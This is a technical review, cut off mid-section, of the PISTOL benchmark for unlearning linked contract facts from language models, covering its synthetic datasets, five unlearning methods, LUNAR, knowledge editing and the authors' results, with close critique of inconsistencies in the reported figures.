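# PISTOL: a benchmark pipeline for unlearning interconnected facts from language models

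## What is PISTOL, and how does it build linked facts?

PISTOL is a method for building data to test machine unlearning in language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. PISTOL generates contracts between invented companies and people, along with questions about what each contract contains. One company can sign many contracts, so the facts a model has to lose share names with facts it has to keep.

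Qiu, Shen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, University College London and Meta introduced the method in June 2024 in a paper titled *PISTOL*. They presented it at a workshop on evaluating generative AI at KDD 2024, a data-mining conference. In March 2025 the group posted a revision titled *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*. The pipeline and the two datasets stayed the same, but the experiments changed. In the 2024 version, the group tested four unlearning methods on two language models and examined what happens when a model must forget several contracts at once. For the 2025 version, they dropped the test of forgetting several contracts and added a fifth method, a third model, a combined error score called the Deviation Score, a comparison with an older benchmark, and an experiment with two real names, Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare.

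### Forgetting one party to a contract

Developers train language models on text collected largely from the web, some of which contains personal or confidential details that a model can later repeat. In the European Union, people can in some cases demand that a company erase data about them, under the right to be forgotten. A trained model has no separate record of each text to delete, because all the training texts together shaped the billions of numerical parameters that store what it learned. Retraining the model without the text would work, but doing so for every request would be too expensive.

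Researchers describe the task with two sets of data. In PISTOL the forget set holds the questions and answers that the model is supposed to lose, and the retained set holds those it is supposed to keep. The ideal outcome, in the notation of *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), is

Unlearn(θ, D_f) ≈ A(D \ D_f)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, D for all the training data, D_f for the forget set and A for the training procedure. In words, the altered model should be about the same as one that trained on everything except the forget set. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field uses the term too freely, holds to this strict definition and rejects the idea that a change in a model's outputs amounts to unlearning. The experiments with PISTOL judge models by their answers to questions, so the looser meaning, that the model no longer gives the information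 out, is the one that applies to them.

Suppose a steel supplier withdraws consent for the use of its data, and a model has learned the supplier's contracts, including a sale to a carmaker. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers usually turn a request about a whole entity into a list of the texts that concern it, so here the list would include the sale. The goal is to remove what the model knows about the supplier and leave its knowledge of every other entity intact. The carmaker never withdrew consent, so the model should still know about its purchases from a glassmaker and its staff's employment contracts. But the sale is a fact about both firms, and an unlearning method that suppresses everything closely related to it may also remove what the model knows about the carmaker's other business.

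We can draw this situation as a knowledge graph, where each entity is a point, or node, and each fact that joins two entities is a line, or edge. In PISTOL, the nodes are companies and people, and each edge is one contract with all its terms. Qiu and colleagues define structural unlearning as removing facts that share entities with other facts in the data. In their main tests, the model has to forget less than the steel supplier asks for. It must forget a single contract and keep all the others, including the other contracts that the same two parties signed.

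### Why the authors did not use TOFU

A benchmark for unlearning, *TOFU* (2024), already existed. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. (The 2024 version of the PISTOL paper mistakenly gives the number of authors as 400.) A researcher trains a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, has it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and checks what remains. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and *ICCU* (2026) still relies on it.

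PISTOL tests how unlearning one fact affects others linked to it. TOFU is poorly suited to this because its invented authors have almost nothing to do with one another. Erasing one novelist leaves no colleague or publisher whose facts might be damaged.

The first of two further complaints concerns the use of GPT-4 to write the test data. When a language model writes the data, patterns from its own training can appear in it, and the facts to be forgotten may overlap with what the tested model had already learned. Maini and colleagues had seen such patterns in a trial batch of 50 authors, where most birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and book titles often reused words like "echoes" and "whispers". They reduced the problem by fixing each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance, though GPT-4 still wrote the text.

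The other complaint is that the answers are long. The prompt for TOFU told GPT-4 to make them "detailed and self-contained", which yields whole sentences. A common metric counts how many words of the correct answer reappear in the model's answer. If the correct answer has fifteen words and only the birthplace is sensitive, a model that reproduces every word except the birthplace has forgotten exactly what it should have, but still scores 14 out of 15.

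Before building a new benchmark, Qiu and colleagues checked whether TOFU, or a lightly revised version of it, would be enough. This check appears only in the 2025 version of the paper. Nine of TOFU's 200 authors were born in the United States, while some countries, such as Zimbabwe and Portugal, have only one author each. The researchers treated a shared country of birth as a weak link. They made Llama2-7B forget three randomly chosen American authors, then authors from the single-author countries, and compared the Deviation Scores (0 is ideal, and higher is worse). Across five unlearning methods, scores were 1.8 to 4.7 points worse for the connected authors than for the isolated ones. The researchers then strengthened the links. For each American author to be forgotten, they picked five other Americans and invented friendships, co-authorships and teaching relationships among them. GPT-4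 wrote ten questions about these ties, which replaced half of the original twenty. With the stronger links, the gaps ranged from 1.9 to 5.9 points.

The group concluded that links of this kind barely affect the model, and that TOFU is unsuitable for studying connected data. The results reasonably support this. A gap of 5 points is small, given that the choice of unlearning method changed the score by almost 50 points in the same experiment. Still, the connected authors were harder to remove in all ten comparisons, and the group did not report the spread around the averages, so readers can't tell whether such gaps could be due to chance. The new friendships were also mentioned only in the questions about the author to be forgotten, while the questions about the five friends stayed the same. Including the ties on both sides might have produced a larger gap, but it would not have resolved the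 other two complaints.

### From a drawing to a list of questions

The pipeline has four steps. In the first, a researcher designs a graph to suit the question under study, choosing how many entities it has and which of them have contracts with each other. For example, to test whether hubs are hard to forget, the researcher draws a graph in which one entity has contracts with many others.

PISTOL next uses a contract template with 20 blanks. It has one template for the sale of goods and one for employment, because these contracts follow a fairly standard form, whereas share subscription agreements, for example, vary with every deal. The blanks in the sales template include the names and addresses of the seller and customer, the date, the goods, quantity and price, the payment deadlines, the delivery address, the warranty period and the governing law. Those in the employment template include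 job title, working hours, hourly pay, holidays, sick leave and notice.

The third step fills the blanks at random. A company name consists of six random letters and a suffix, as in "Empblq LLC". A person's first name and surname have four letters each, as in "Jkeq Cyfz". An address is three digits, six letters and a street type, as in "442 Rcvvyy Boulevard". Dates, contract terms and jurisdictions are also random.

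Finally, each blank becomes one question with a short answer. If Empblq LLC is the seller and X the customer, the list for their contract includes:

- What was the address of Empblq LLC in the contract with X?
- What was the late payment interest rate based on the contract between Empblq LLC and X?
- Who would decide the shipping method based on the contract between Empblq LLC and X?
- Which jurisdiction's laws govern the contract between Empblq LLC and X?

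The answers are an address, a number, one of the parties and a place, with no surrounding text. This mostly avoids the word-counting problem with TOFU's long answers.

Eighteen of the 20 sales questions name both parties. The other two ask for one party's name and identify the contract by the other party and the date. These repeated names link the facts. Two contracts of the same company share only the company's name and presumably its address, while their prices, deadlines and warranties are random and unrelated. Real business ties involve more than a shared name (a supplier's late delivery can delay its customer's own deliveries), but researchers can count shared names exactly.

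Contracts suit this purpose because each one states plainly which entities it joins, and an entity can sign any number of them. Qiu and colleagues give this reason first in the 2024 version. News articles and books also connect people and firms, but in no fixed format, so a tester could not ask the same 20 questions about each. Contracts can also include extra features. By controlling the signing date, for example, a researcher could test whether a model can forget outdated agreements and keep current ones.

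Real contracts would still have been a poor choice, because most are confidential, good public collections are scarce, and a model might have seen the public ones in its original training. Using random letters for names avoids the last problem. No model saw Empblq LLC in its original training, so a model that can state the company's address learned it from the test data. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, gives the same reason for using PISTOL data. The protection is weaker for questions with few plausible answers. For example, only two parties could plausibly pay for shipping, so a model that has unlearned the contract can still guess.

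### The two datasets

The group built two datasets with the pipeline. Dataset 1 has 24 entities and 20 contracts, which are either sales contracts between companies or employment contracts between a company and a person. Each contract has 20 questions, for a total of 400, and *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) reports the same total for its experiments on this dataset. Letters stand for the randomly named entities, and pairs of letters stand for contracts. For example, AB and AC are sales contracts, and An is the employment contract between company A and person n. Company A is the hub, with eight contracts.

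Companies E and F and the person q serve as a control because none of them has any tie to A or B. E has a sales contract with F (EF) and employs q under another contract (Eq). After a model has forgotten one of A's contracts, a researcher can ask it about EF and Eq to measure the damage to facts that share no name with the forgotten contract, separately for sales and employment. E, F and q cannot be the only detached group, because the published counts give 20 contracts among 24 parties, which must form at least four separate groups.

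Dataset 1 has a symmetric layout, so many of its contracts occupy equivalent positions, and choosing a different one to forget changes little. Dataset 2 is more varied, with three separate groups of ten companies that differ in density, meaning how many of the possible contracts within a group exist. In the first group, the companies form a chain, each trading with the next. In the last, every company has a contract with every other, which covers all 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs. Dataset 2 contains only sales contracts, so contract type doesn't affect the comparison.

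| Group in Dataset 2 | Contracts | Density | Average contracts per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Middle | 21 or 27 | 47% or 60% | 4.2 or 5.4 |
| Full | 45 | 100% | 9 |

The middle row has two entries because Qiu and colleagues, in both versions of the paper, give that group 21 contracts in one passage and 27 in another, without comment. The order of the three groups is the same either way, but anyone plotting difficulty against density won't know where to put the middle point.

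Density describes a whole group. For a single contract the group uses a measure called inter-connectivity, which adds up the contracts that its two parties have signed and subtracts one:

inter-connectivity of a contract = (contracts of the first party) + (contracts of the second party) − 1

One is subtracted because both counts include the contract itself. A has signed eight contracts and B seven, so AB comes to 8 + 7 − 1 = 14. C has signed only the one with A, so AC comes to 8 + 1 − 1 = 8. As long as no two parties have signed more than one contract with each other, the result is the number of contracts that involve at least one of the two, including the contract in question. Of the 19 contracts a model must keep, 13 mention A or B when it has to forget AB, but only 7 mention A or C when it has to forget AC. Both are sales contracts, so comparing them varies the number of links while holding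 the type of contract fixed. This comparison is the main evidence for the finding that connected facts are harder to forget.

In the full group of Dataset 2, each company has nine contracts, so the two companies in any contract have 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 distinct contracts in total, counting their shared contract once. In the chain, the total is 3, or 2 for a contract at either end.

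## How are unlearning methods tested on PISTOL, and which do best?

PISTOL's companies are invented, so testers have to train a model on the contracts before they can try to make it unlearn one. Qiu and colleagues train an existing model on every question and answer in a dataset. They used Meta's Llama2-7B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B in the 2024 version, and added Google's Gemma-7B in the 2025 version.

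PISTOL trains the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to adjust and training takes less compute. After 20 passes through the dataset, which take up to two hours on one graphics card, the model answers every question correctly.

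The group then picks a contract and applies an unlearning method to its 20 questions for 20 passes, which makes 100 updates at four questions per update. Some methods also train on retained questions, but they use at most one for each forgotten question, so a single pass covers no more than 20 of the 380 retained questions in Dataset 1. Afterwards the group tests the model again on both the forgotten and the retained questions. The published scores are averages over repeated runs.

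### Scoring the answers

The main metric is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. If the correct address is "442 Rcvvyy Boulevard" and the model answers "442 Tncnje Boulevard", it scores 2/3. The metric works less well on TOFU's long answers. A good method brings the average close to 0 on the forget set and keeps it close to 1 on the retained set.

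For the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues also tested whether unlearning damaged general knowledge, using TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts. After unlearning AC, the less connected sales contract, Llama2 scored 0.85 to 0.96 on these questions and Mistral scored 0.92 to 0.97, depending on the method.

Two further metrics look at how the model ranks possible answers. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it ranks every token it could produce next. For a correct answer with n tokens:

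mean reciprocal rank = (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rankₙ) / n

top hit ratio = (number of correct tokens ranked in the top 100) / n

If the three tokens of an answer rank 1st, 2nd and 200th, the mean reciprocal rank is about 0.50 and the top hit ratio is 0.67. In principle, these metrics could reveal traces of an answer that the model no longer gives.

Mean reciprocal rank and top hit ratio are hard to interpret in practice. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama2 on every contract except the one to be forgotten. The model answered all the retained questions correctly, but its mean reciprocal rank on them was only 0.217. A perfect answer with no extra text should score 1. Its top hit ratio on the contract it had never seen was 0.686, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a model remembers anything.

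In the 2025 version, Qiu and colleagues combined the two ROUGE scores into the Deviation Score, which is the distance from the ideal result of 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retained set:

Deviation Score = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

For example, after gradient ascent on AC, Llama2 scored 0.267 on the forget set and 0.805 on the retained set. The errors are 0.267 and 1 − 0.805 = 0.195, so the score is 100 × √(0.0713 + 0.0380) = 33.1. A model scores 100 if it has forgotten nothing or if it has forgotten everything, including what it should have kept.

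### The five methods

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is high when the model assigns the correct text a low probability. Below, L(D_f) is the average loss on the forget set and L(D_r) is the average loss on the retained set.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

maximise L(D_f)

Each update makes the correct answers less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so the updates can continue until the model breaks down. The formula also has no term to protect the retained set.

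**Gradient difference** adds ordinary training on retained questions:

minimise −L(D_f) + L(D_r)

**Gradient ascent with a KL penalty**, which the authors call UKL, protects the retained set in another way:

minimise −L(D_f) + average over D_r of KL(M_before ‖ M_now)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, in this case the model's next-token predictions before and after unlearning. The KL penalty discourages changes to these predictions, whereas gradient difference rewards correct answers on the retained set.

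**DPO** stands for direct preference optimisation, a technique that developers normally use to train models on human preferences. In its usual form, each question x comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability before training, β is a positive constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The formula that Qiu and colleagues print under this name is much simpler:

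minimise L(D_r) + L(D_f,idk)

D_f,idk contains the questions to be forgotten, with their answers replaced by variations on "I don't know". The printed formula describes ordinary training on these new answers and the retained facts. It isn't DPO in the usual sense, because it includes no rejected answer and no comparison with the earlier model. If the experiments used this formula, the old answer becomes less likely only because the new one displaces it. The preprint of *Editing as Unlearning* gives the same formula under the same name, and both papers follow TOFU in using it.

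**NPO**, or negative preference optimisation, keeps only the rejected answer. Qiu and colleagues describe it in words, without a formula. The loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed for it in 2024 is

minimise (2/β) × average over D_f of log(1 + [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^β)

where y is the answer to forget. If r stands for the ratio π/π_ref, each update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the updates fade out once the model has forgotten an answer. This makes a breakdown less likely than with plain gradient ascent.

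Qiu and colleagues suggest that DPO and NPO handle linked facts better because both train the model towards answers like "I don't know" instead of using gradient ascent. This is true of their version of DPO, but NPO has no replacement answers and is a damped form of gradient ascent.

### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. The model forgets little if the rate is too low and also loses the retained facts if it is too high. In the 2025 version, the group tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005, discarded those that pushed the retained ROUGE score below a threshold, and chose the one that produced the most forgetting from the rest. They don't give the threshold, but Shen and colleagues used about 0.8 for the same five methods. The lowest retained score on AC in the 2025 version is 0.793, which suggests a similar limit.

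In the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues give no such rule and say only that they chose rates with a good balance between forgetting and retention. But the AC scores for Llama2 and Mistral are the same in both versions, with one exception, so the group probably kept the earlier runs and stated the rule afterwards.

PISTOL uses the same learning rate on every contract for a given method and model, so differences between contracts can't come from tuning. As a result, some runs fall below the threshold. On Dataset 2, for example, the KL method left Llama2 with retained scores of only 0.41 to 0.53.

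The PISTOL paper describes this sensitivity as a practical weakness. A company that receives many deletion requests can't easily search for a new learning rate each time, and a rate that works for one model may fail on another. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the best rate for Gemma was ten times higher with the KL method than with DPO. The preprint *Editing as Unlearning* used one DPO rate, adapted from the PISTOL work, for both Llama2 and Mistral. Llama2 kept a retained score of 0.86, but Mistral's fell to 0.06. In the PISTOL paper, Mistral had kept 0.949 after DPO on AC. An unsuitable learning rate is the most likely cause of the difference, though other details of the two experiments may also have differed.

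### DPO does best on contract AC

The table shows the Deviation Scores from the 2025 version after each model unlearned AC. Lower is better.

| Method | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 | 11.5 | 26.3 |
| Gradient difference | 29.4 | 26.4 | 32.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 33.1 | 21.4 | 50.9 |
| NPO | 37.8 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| KL penalty | 54.6 | 74.0 | 60.3 |

DPO comes first on all three models. Its lead is clearest on Mistral, which reproduced only 10% of the words in the forgotten answers and 95% of those in the retained answers. (The 2024 version gives the forget score as 0.000 instead of 0.103, which would make the Deviation Score 5.1. The change is not explained.) On Gemma, DPO removed the most but also did the most damage, with a retained score of 0.808 against 0.893 for gradient difference. Someone who cares more about retention than forgetting might prefer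 gradient difference on that model.

The KL method ranks last in every test. Qiu and colleagues had to keep its learning rate low to protect the retained set, and the models still reproduced more than half of the answers they were meant to forget. The researchers suspect that the method's penalty for changing predictions also preserves what the model should forget.

NPO does worse than gradient difference on every model and beats gradient ascent only on Gemma. Its updates shrink as unlearning proceeds, which is meant to keep the model from breaking down. This brought little benefit here, perhaps because the retention threshold had already ruled out learning rates that caused a breakdown.

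These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, several generations behind current ones, and the ranking may not hold for larger models. Researchers have since tried newer unlearning methods on PISTOL, though on models of similar size and age.

### LUNAR redirects the model towards a refusal

LUNAR, short for LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection, uses a model's existing ability to refuse. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a question. Harmful requests produce activations that lead a safety-trained model to decline. Shen and colleagues shift the activations for questions about the facts to be forgotten towards those for harmful requests, so that the model declines to answer them too.

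They begin by computing the shift at a given layer:

r = (average activation on prompts the model refuses) − (average activation on the forget set)

Next they look for the layer where adding r works best. They compare the model's responses with apologies for not having the information and with refusals that mention harm or danger, then choose the layer where responses are most similar to the apologies and least similar to the refusals. Finally, they retrain only one weight matrix in that layer. If a is the original activation, training reduces the distance to a + r for a forgotten question and to a for a retained one.

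When asked for the date of a contract it was meant to forget, Llama2 gave a wrong date after gradient ascent and the correct one after the KL method. After DPO, its answer was "I'm not sure what you're asking." After LUNAR, its answer named the two companies and stated that it could not determine the effective date of their contract.

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on Dataset 1, replacing Mistral with Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Several of their Gemma results match those for AB in the PISTOL paper, so the forgotten contract appears to be AB, the highly connected one. The Deviation Scores below are therefore not comparable with those for AC.

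| Method | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Retraining without the contract | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| Gradient difference | 54.9 | 35.5 | 30.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 57.6 | 32.7 |
| KL penalty | 54.3 | 73.5 | 54.4 |

The paper's claim of scores up to 11.7 times lower than those of existing methods comes from comparing LUNAR with the KL method on Gemma. Compared with DPO, LUNAR's scores are about three to four times lower, which is still a large improvement. Retraining, the ideal that unlearning tries to imitate, does worse than both LUNAR and DPO because a retrained model guesses, and some guesses share words with the correct answer. A refusal shares almost none, which favours LUNAR and DPO if one accepts refusal as forgetting.

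LUNAR also needed less tuning, since the same learning rate worked for all three models on PISTOL. When Llama2 unlearned AB and then AC, it scored 0.848 on the retained data with LUNAR, 0.565 with DPO and 0.145 with gradient ascent. It scored 0.850 with gradient difference, but still reproduced about half of the answers it was meant to forget.

The researchers also tried to recover the forgotten answers by skipping the altered layers, subtracting the shift r, storing the weights less precisely and rephrasing the questions. They ran these tests on a variant of LUNAR that alters several layers, and no forget score rose above 0.167. However, a model can score low on rephrased questions without having forgotten the answers. In the preprint of *Editing as Unlearning*, Llama2 edited with a method called GRACE still correctly answered every question it was meant to forget when the original wording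 was used, but its score fell to 0.22 when the questions were rephrased.

Six of the 2025 PISTOL paper's seven authors also worked on LUNAR, so the dataset, the Deviation Score and the best-scoring method come from largely the same people.

### Knowledge editing does worse than the older methods

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, for instance to update the name of a president. *Editing as Unlearning* turns this into an unlearning method by making the new answer a refusal. Four of its authors also worked on PISTOL. The paper recommends two editing methods in particular:

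- **AlphaEdit** treats part of the model as a memory that links questions to answers, and alters the weights that hold the chosen fact. It restricts the changes to directions that should leave other stored knowledge unaffected.
- **WISE** stores edits in a separate set of weights, called a side memory, and leaves the main weights as they were.

Both did well on facts that the models had learned in their original training, such as who wrote a famous novel. On Llama2, they balanced forgetting and retention better than all four older methods in the comparison. The result was different on PISTOL. The next table shows the ROUGE scores after each model unlearned 20 questions, and the Deviation Scores calculated from them.

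| Method | Llama2: forget | Llama2: retained | Llama2: Deviation Score | Mistral: forget | Mistral: retained | Mistral: Deviation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.80 | 32.0 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 32.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.69 | 34.9 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.18 | 0.86 | 22.8 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 94.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.98 | 82.0 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 66.5 |
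| WISE | 0.68 | 0.94 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 64.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.05 | 0.25 | 75.2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 88.1 |

WISE left most of the answers it was meant to remove in Llama2 and erased most of the answers it was meant to keep in Mistral. AlphaEdit removed the target contract from both models but also removed most of the other contracts. These results contradict the paper's claim that both methods "consistently perform well across all settings". The paper points out that some older methods have the advantage of training on retained questions, but gradient ascent, which doesn't use them, also beat WISE and AlphaEdit on both models.

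The authors suggest that models store facts from their original training differently from facts they learn later, and that editing methods suit the original facts. PISTOL's questions are also very similar to each other, which may contribute. When Llama2 unlearned 40 questions with AlphaEdit, in an experiment that appears only in the preprint, its score on the retained contracts fell to 0.01, while its score on real-world facts was still 0.73. The edits damaged answers to questions with the same wording, and often the same company names, much more than they damaged unrelated knowledge.

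## Do links between facts make them harder to unlearn?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that a contract becomes harder to unlearn as its two parties sign more contracts with others. Their main evidence is a comparison of two sales contracts, AB, with an inter-connectivity of 14, and AC, with 8. They made each model forget either AB or AC, using the same method and learning rate, and compared the results.

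### AB is usually harder to forget than AC

The table gives AB's Deviation Scores from the 2025 version. The number in brackets is the difference from AC, so a plus sign means AB was harder to unlearn.

| Method | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 (+21.3) | 35.8 (+14.4) | 57.6 (+6.7) |
| Gradient difference | 65.6 (+36.2) | 36.0 (+9.6) | 35.5 (+2.8) |
| KL penalty | 70.3 (+15.7) | 66.8 (−7.2) | 73.5 (+13.2) |
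| DPO | 31.6 (+6.5) | 19.3 (+7.8) | 28.9 (+2.6) |
| NPO | 39.8 (+2.0) | 36.1 (+4.6) | 39.4 (+1.0) |

AB has a worse (higher) score than AC in 14 of the 15 pairs. The exception is the KL method on Mistral, although Qiu and colleagues describe AB's scores as "consistently higher across all unlearning methods". NPO on Gemma may be a second exception. The printed score for AB is 39.4, but the ROUGE scores beside it (0.328 on the forget set and 0.845 on the retained set) give 36.3, which is lower than the 38.4 for AC.

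Five of the gaps are below 5 points: all three for NPO, and those for gradient difference and DPO on Gemma. PISTOL treated gaps of 1.8 to 5.9 points as too small to matter when checking whether TOFU would suit its purpose. By that standard, these five show no clear effect either.

Most of the extra difficulty comes from incomplete forgetting. With gradient difference, Llama2 still reproduced 65% of the words in the AB answers, compared with 28% for AC, yet it kept the retained facts slightly better after unlearning AB (0.944 against 0.920). But in 11 of the 15 pairs, the retained score was lower after unlearning AB, by 0.02 to 0.08. The survival of the fact itself is a larger effect here than damage to its neighbours, which was the worry behind PISTOL. PISTOL reports no separate score for the other contracts of A and B, so readers can't tell whether the damage was worse there.

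A retained score of 0.944 also leaves room for stronger unlearning. In the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher learning rate makes models forget highly connected contracts better. AB is therefore harder to forget at a given learning rate, but they didn't report whether it would still be harder at a rate tuned for it.

Mean reciprocal rank, which reflects how highly a model still ranks the forgotten answers, mostly agrees with the main scores. It was higher for AB than for AC in nine of the ten pairs on Llama2 and Mistral, but on Gemma it was higher for AC with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. Gemma's figures for DPO on AB can't all be right. They show every correct token of the retained answers ranked first, but a score of only 0.785 on those answers. The score should be 1, because the models always output the top-ranked token.

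A bigger weakness is that the comparison has only one contract on each side. Repeating the runs shows how much the training varies, but not how much two equally connected contracts differ. AB could be harder to unlearn for some other reason, for example because its random answers happen to match answers the model keeps.

### Denser groups are harder, except with DPO

Dataset 2 allows a broader test because the researchers picked the contracts to forget at random from three groups of companies. The 2024 version of the paper reports five random picks per group and the 2025 version reports three runs, although most of the averages are identical in both. The next table shows the 2025 Deviation Scores for the chain, the middle group and the full group, in that order.

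| Method | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43.0, 46.9, 57.6 | 27.5, 38.1, 40.5 | 30.9, 36.5, 41.6 |
| Gradient difference | 53.8, 59.8, 62.3 | 27.5, 37.7, 43.6 | 29.1, 29.4, 37.2 |
| KL penalty | 55.8, 64.9, 56.0 | 42.5, 46.4, 61.3 | 60.5, 77.6, 64.1 |
| DPO | 22.1, 22.0, 23.0 | 3.8, 7.6, 5.0 | 17.1, 15.7, 16.9 |
| NPO | 20.8, 21.2, 20.8 | 23.5, 40.0, 40.9 | 26.9, 35.6, 38.8 |

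In nine of the 15 rows, the score rises from the first group to the second and again from the second to the third. Gradient ascent and gradient difference show this pattern on every model, so they are the best evidence for an effect of density. DPO's score hardly changes, and the KL method's score peaks in the middle group on two models. As with AB, the problem is mainly incomplete forgetting. With gradient ascent, Llama2 kept at least 99% of the retained answers in all three groups, while its forget score rose from 0.430 to 0.576.

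The results for NPO on Llama2 probably contain a copying error. The ROUGE scores for the chain and the full group are identical, including the spread between runs, but the mean reciprocal ranks and top hit ratios differ. This row therefore gives little evidence about the effect of density.

The supplementary results contain other errors. The 2024 version gives a mean reciprocal rank of 2.201, although the maximum is 1. In the 2025 version, the columns for that metric repeat ROUGE scores for four of the five methods on Mistral's middle group. The 2025 version also changes the ROUGE scores for the KL method on Mistral (from 0.935 to 0.613 on the full group's forget set, for example) without changing the other metrics to match. None of this affects the rows for gradient ascent and gradient difference.

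### Real names in invented contracts

For the 2025 version, the researchers also tested two names that the models already knew. In the full group of Dataset 2, they replaced one company's name and address with those of either the investment bank Goldman Sachs or William Shakespeare. They couldn't count the facts about each name in the models' original training data, so they used the number of web search results instead. Goldman Sachs had 1.5 times as many results as Shakespeare, so they treated it as more connected.

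Contracts with Goldman Sachs were harder to unlearn in 12 of the 15 pairs of method and model. The exceptions were KL on Llama2 and Mistral, and DPO on Mistral. With gradient ascent, the Deviation Scores were 62.1 against 58.2 on Llama2, 45.1 against 28.4 on Mistral, and 56.3 against 42.7 on Gemma. Goldman Sachs also scored worse than the invented companies in the same group in 13 of the 15 pairs, and Shakespeare did so in 10.

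Qiu and colleagues take these results as evidence that their finding extends to facts from a model's original training. But the models learned the Goldman Sachs contracts in the same later training as all the others, and nearly every answer they had to forget, such as a price or a warranty period, was randomly invented. At most, the name and address came from the original training. The models didn't have to forget that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, for example. The experiment tests whether new facts are harder to remove when they involve a familiar name. It uses only two such names, a company and a person, and all the other parties to the contracts are companies. Search results also measure how often people mention a name, not how many other entities it has ties to.

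Facts from original training seem to behave differently. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models already knew, with invented ones they had taught the models. Under NPO, scores on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while scores on the real ones fell much more slowly. If the same holds for text, PISTOL's contracts are easier to remove than the knowledge that most deletion requests would concern.

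A more direct test needs a model with public training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, used OLMo-7B and counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appear close together in its training data. They then made the model unlearn either 100 common facts or 100 rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the common facts were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped answering questions about the common facts correctly, its performance on true-or-false versions stayed at or above 99%. This fits the idea that well-known facts resist unlearning, but Krishnan and colleagues measured how common a fact is, not how many links it has.

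A model can also infer some real facts from others. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that unlearning looked much less effective when the evaluation accounted for related facts that could reveal the forgotten one. PISTOL has almost no links of this kind because its contract terms are random.

### Forgetting three contracts at once

In the 2024 version, the group also made the models forget AC together with AC2 and AC3, two contracts of the same type and interconnectivity. The table shows the ROUGE scores on the retained set, where 1 is ideal.

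| Method | Llama2: one contract | Llama2: three contracts | Mistral: one contract | Mistral: three contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.805 | 0.000 | 0.890 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.920 | 0.760 | 0.959 | 0.020 |
| KL penalty | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.968 | 0.012 |
| DPO | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.003 |

On Mistral, every method destroyed nearly all the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent also wiped out general knowledge on both models, cutting scores on real-world questions to almost 0.

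Qiu and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle with larger requests. However, they kept both the learning rate and the number of passes fixed, so the number of updates also rose from 100 to 300:

60 questions ÷ 4 per update × 20 passes = 300 updates

An extra 200 updates might have broken the models even with a single contract to forget. Running one contract for 300 updates, or three contracts for 100, would have separated the effect of more updates from the effect of more contracts. PISTOL reports neither run, but it does suggest lowering the learning rate for larger unlearning requests.

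Retention didn't suffer only with DPO on Llama2, and part of that row is suspect. Its three forget-set figures, including the spread between runs, are identical to those for forgetting the employment contract An in a different experiment. The retained score of 0.987 isn't duplicated, so Llama2 may well have kept its other contracts, but how much it forgot is uncertain.

### Damage to contracts of the same type

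Unlearning one contract can also damage a model's knowledge of contracts that share no names with it. To show this, the researchers made models forget either AC, a sales contract, or An, an equally interconnected employment contract. They then asked the models about the control contracts, EF (sales) and Eq (employment).

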